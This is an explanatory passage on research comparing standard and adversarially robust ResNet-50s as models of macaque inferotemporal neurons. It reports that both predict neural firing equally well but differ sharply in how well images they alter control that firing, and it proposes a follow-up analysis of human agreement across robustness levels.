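In *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared a standard and a robust ResNet-50 as models of neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a brain area involved in recognising objects. They showed 800 photographs to a macaque and used each network's internal responses to predict the firing at each recording site. The two networks predicted responses to new photographs about equally well.

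The researchers then used each network to alter ten photographs in small steps, so that the predicted firing ran from suppressed to enhanced. The next day, they showed the altered pictures to the monkey and compared the predicted firing with the actual firing. At the five most reliable sites, the average correlation was 0.855 for pictures made with the robust network and 0.470 for those made with the standard one. In a second monkey, the averages were 0.711 and 0.308.

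Two networks can predict a neuron's responses equally well but differ in how well they control it. For example, faces in photographs usually come with hair, so a network can predict a face-sensitive neuron's responses from hair texture alone. But if the neuron responds to the outline of the face, adding hair to a picture won't make it fire. Prince and colleagues saw this kind of difference, with the standard network changing hair and fur and the robust one changing the contours of faces.

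The experiment holds the architecture, the monkey and the fitting method fixed, but it compares only one checkpoint of each kind and records only from regions specialised for faces. A larger version, described by Wang (2025) in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, covered five macaques, more visual areas and ten networks. Pictures made with adversarially trained ResNets and vision transformers consistently changed firing in the intended way, which makes it less likely that the original result was due to a peculiarity of one checkpoint.

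The 2026 conference abstract *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* summarises further work by the same group. Networks that fail to control neurons tend to make fine, high-frequency changes to the pictures, which have less effect on the neurons. Some of these networks can still predict which pictures made with other networks will work. A standard network may thus contain much of the right information about a neuron but, when used to change a picture, mostly alter details that the neuron barely responds to.

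None of these experiments measures how agreement with people changes with ε under one training recipe. A researcher could measure this without recruiting new participants, because Reznik and colleagues have published their images and the participants' answers. Salman and colleagues' ResNet-50s, from ε = 0 to ℓ∞ 8/255, share a recipe and were not used to make the images. Running them on all 1,008 images would show whether agreement with people rises or falls as ε grows. However, the images were designed to expose errors in robust classifiers, and a network trained at 4/255 may share more of those errors than a standard one. A second set of images, designed to make standard classifiers disagree, would help check for this bias.
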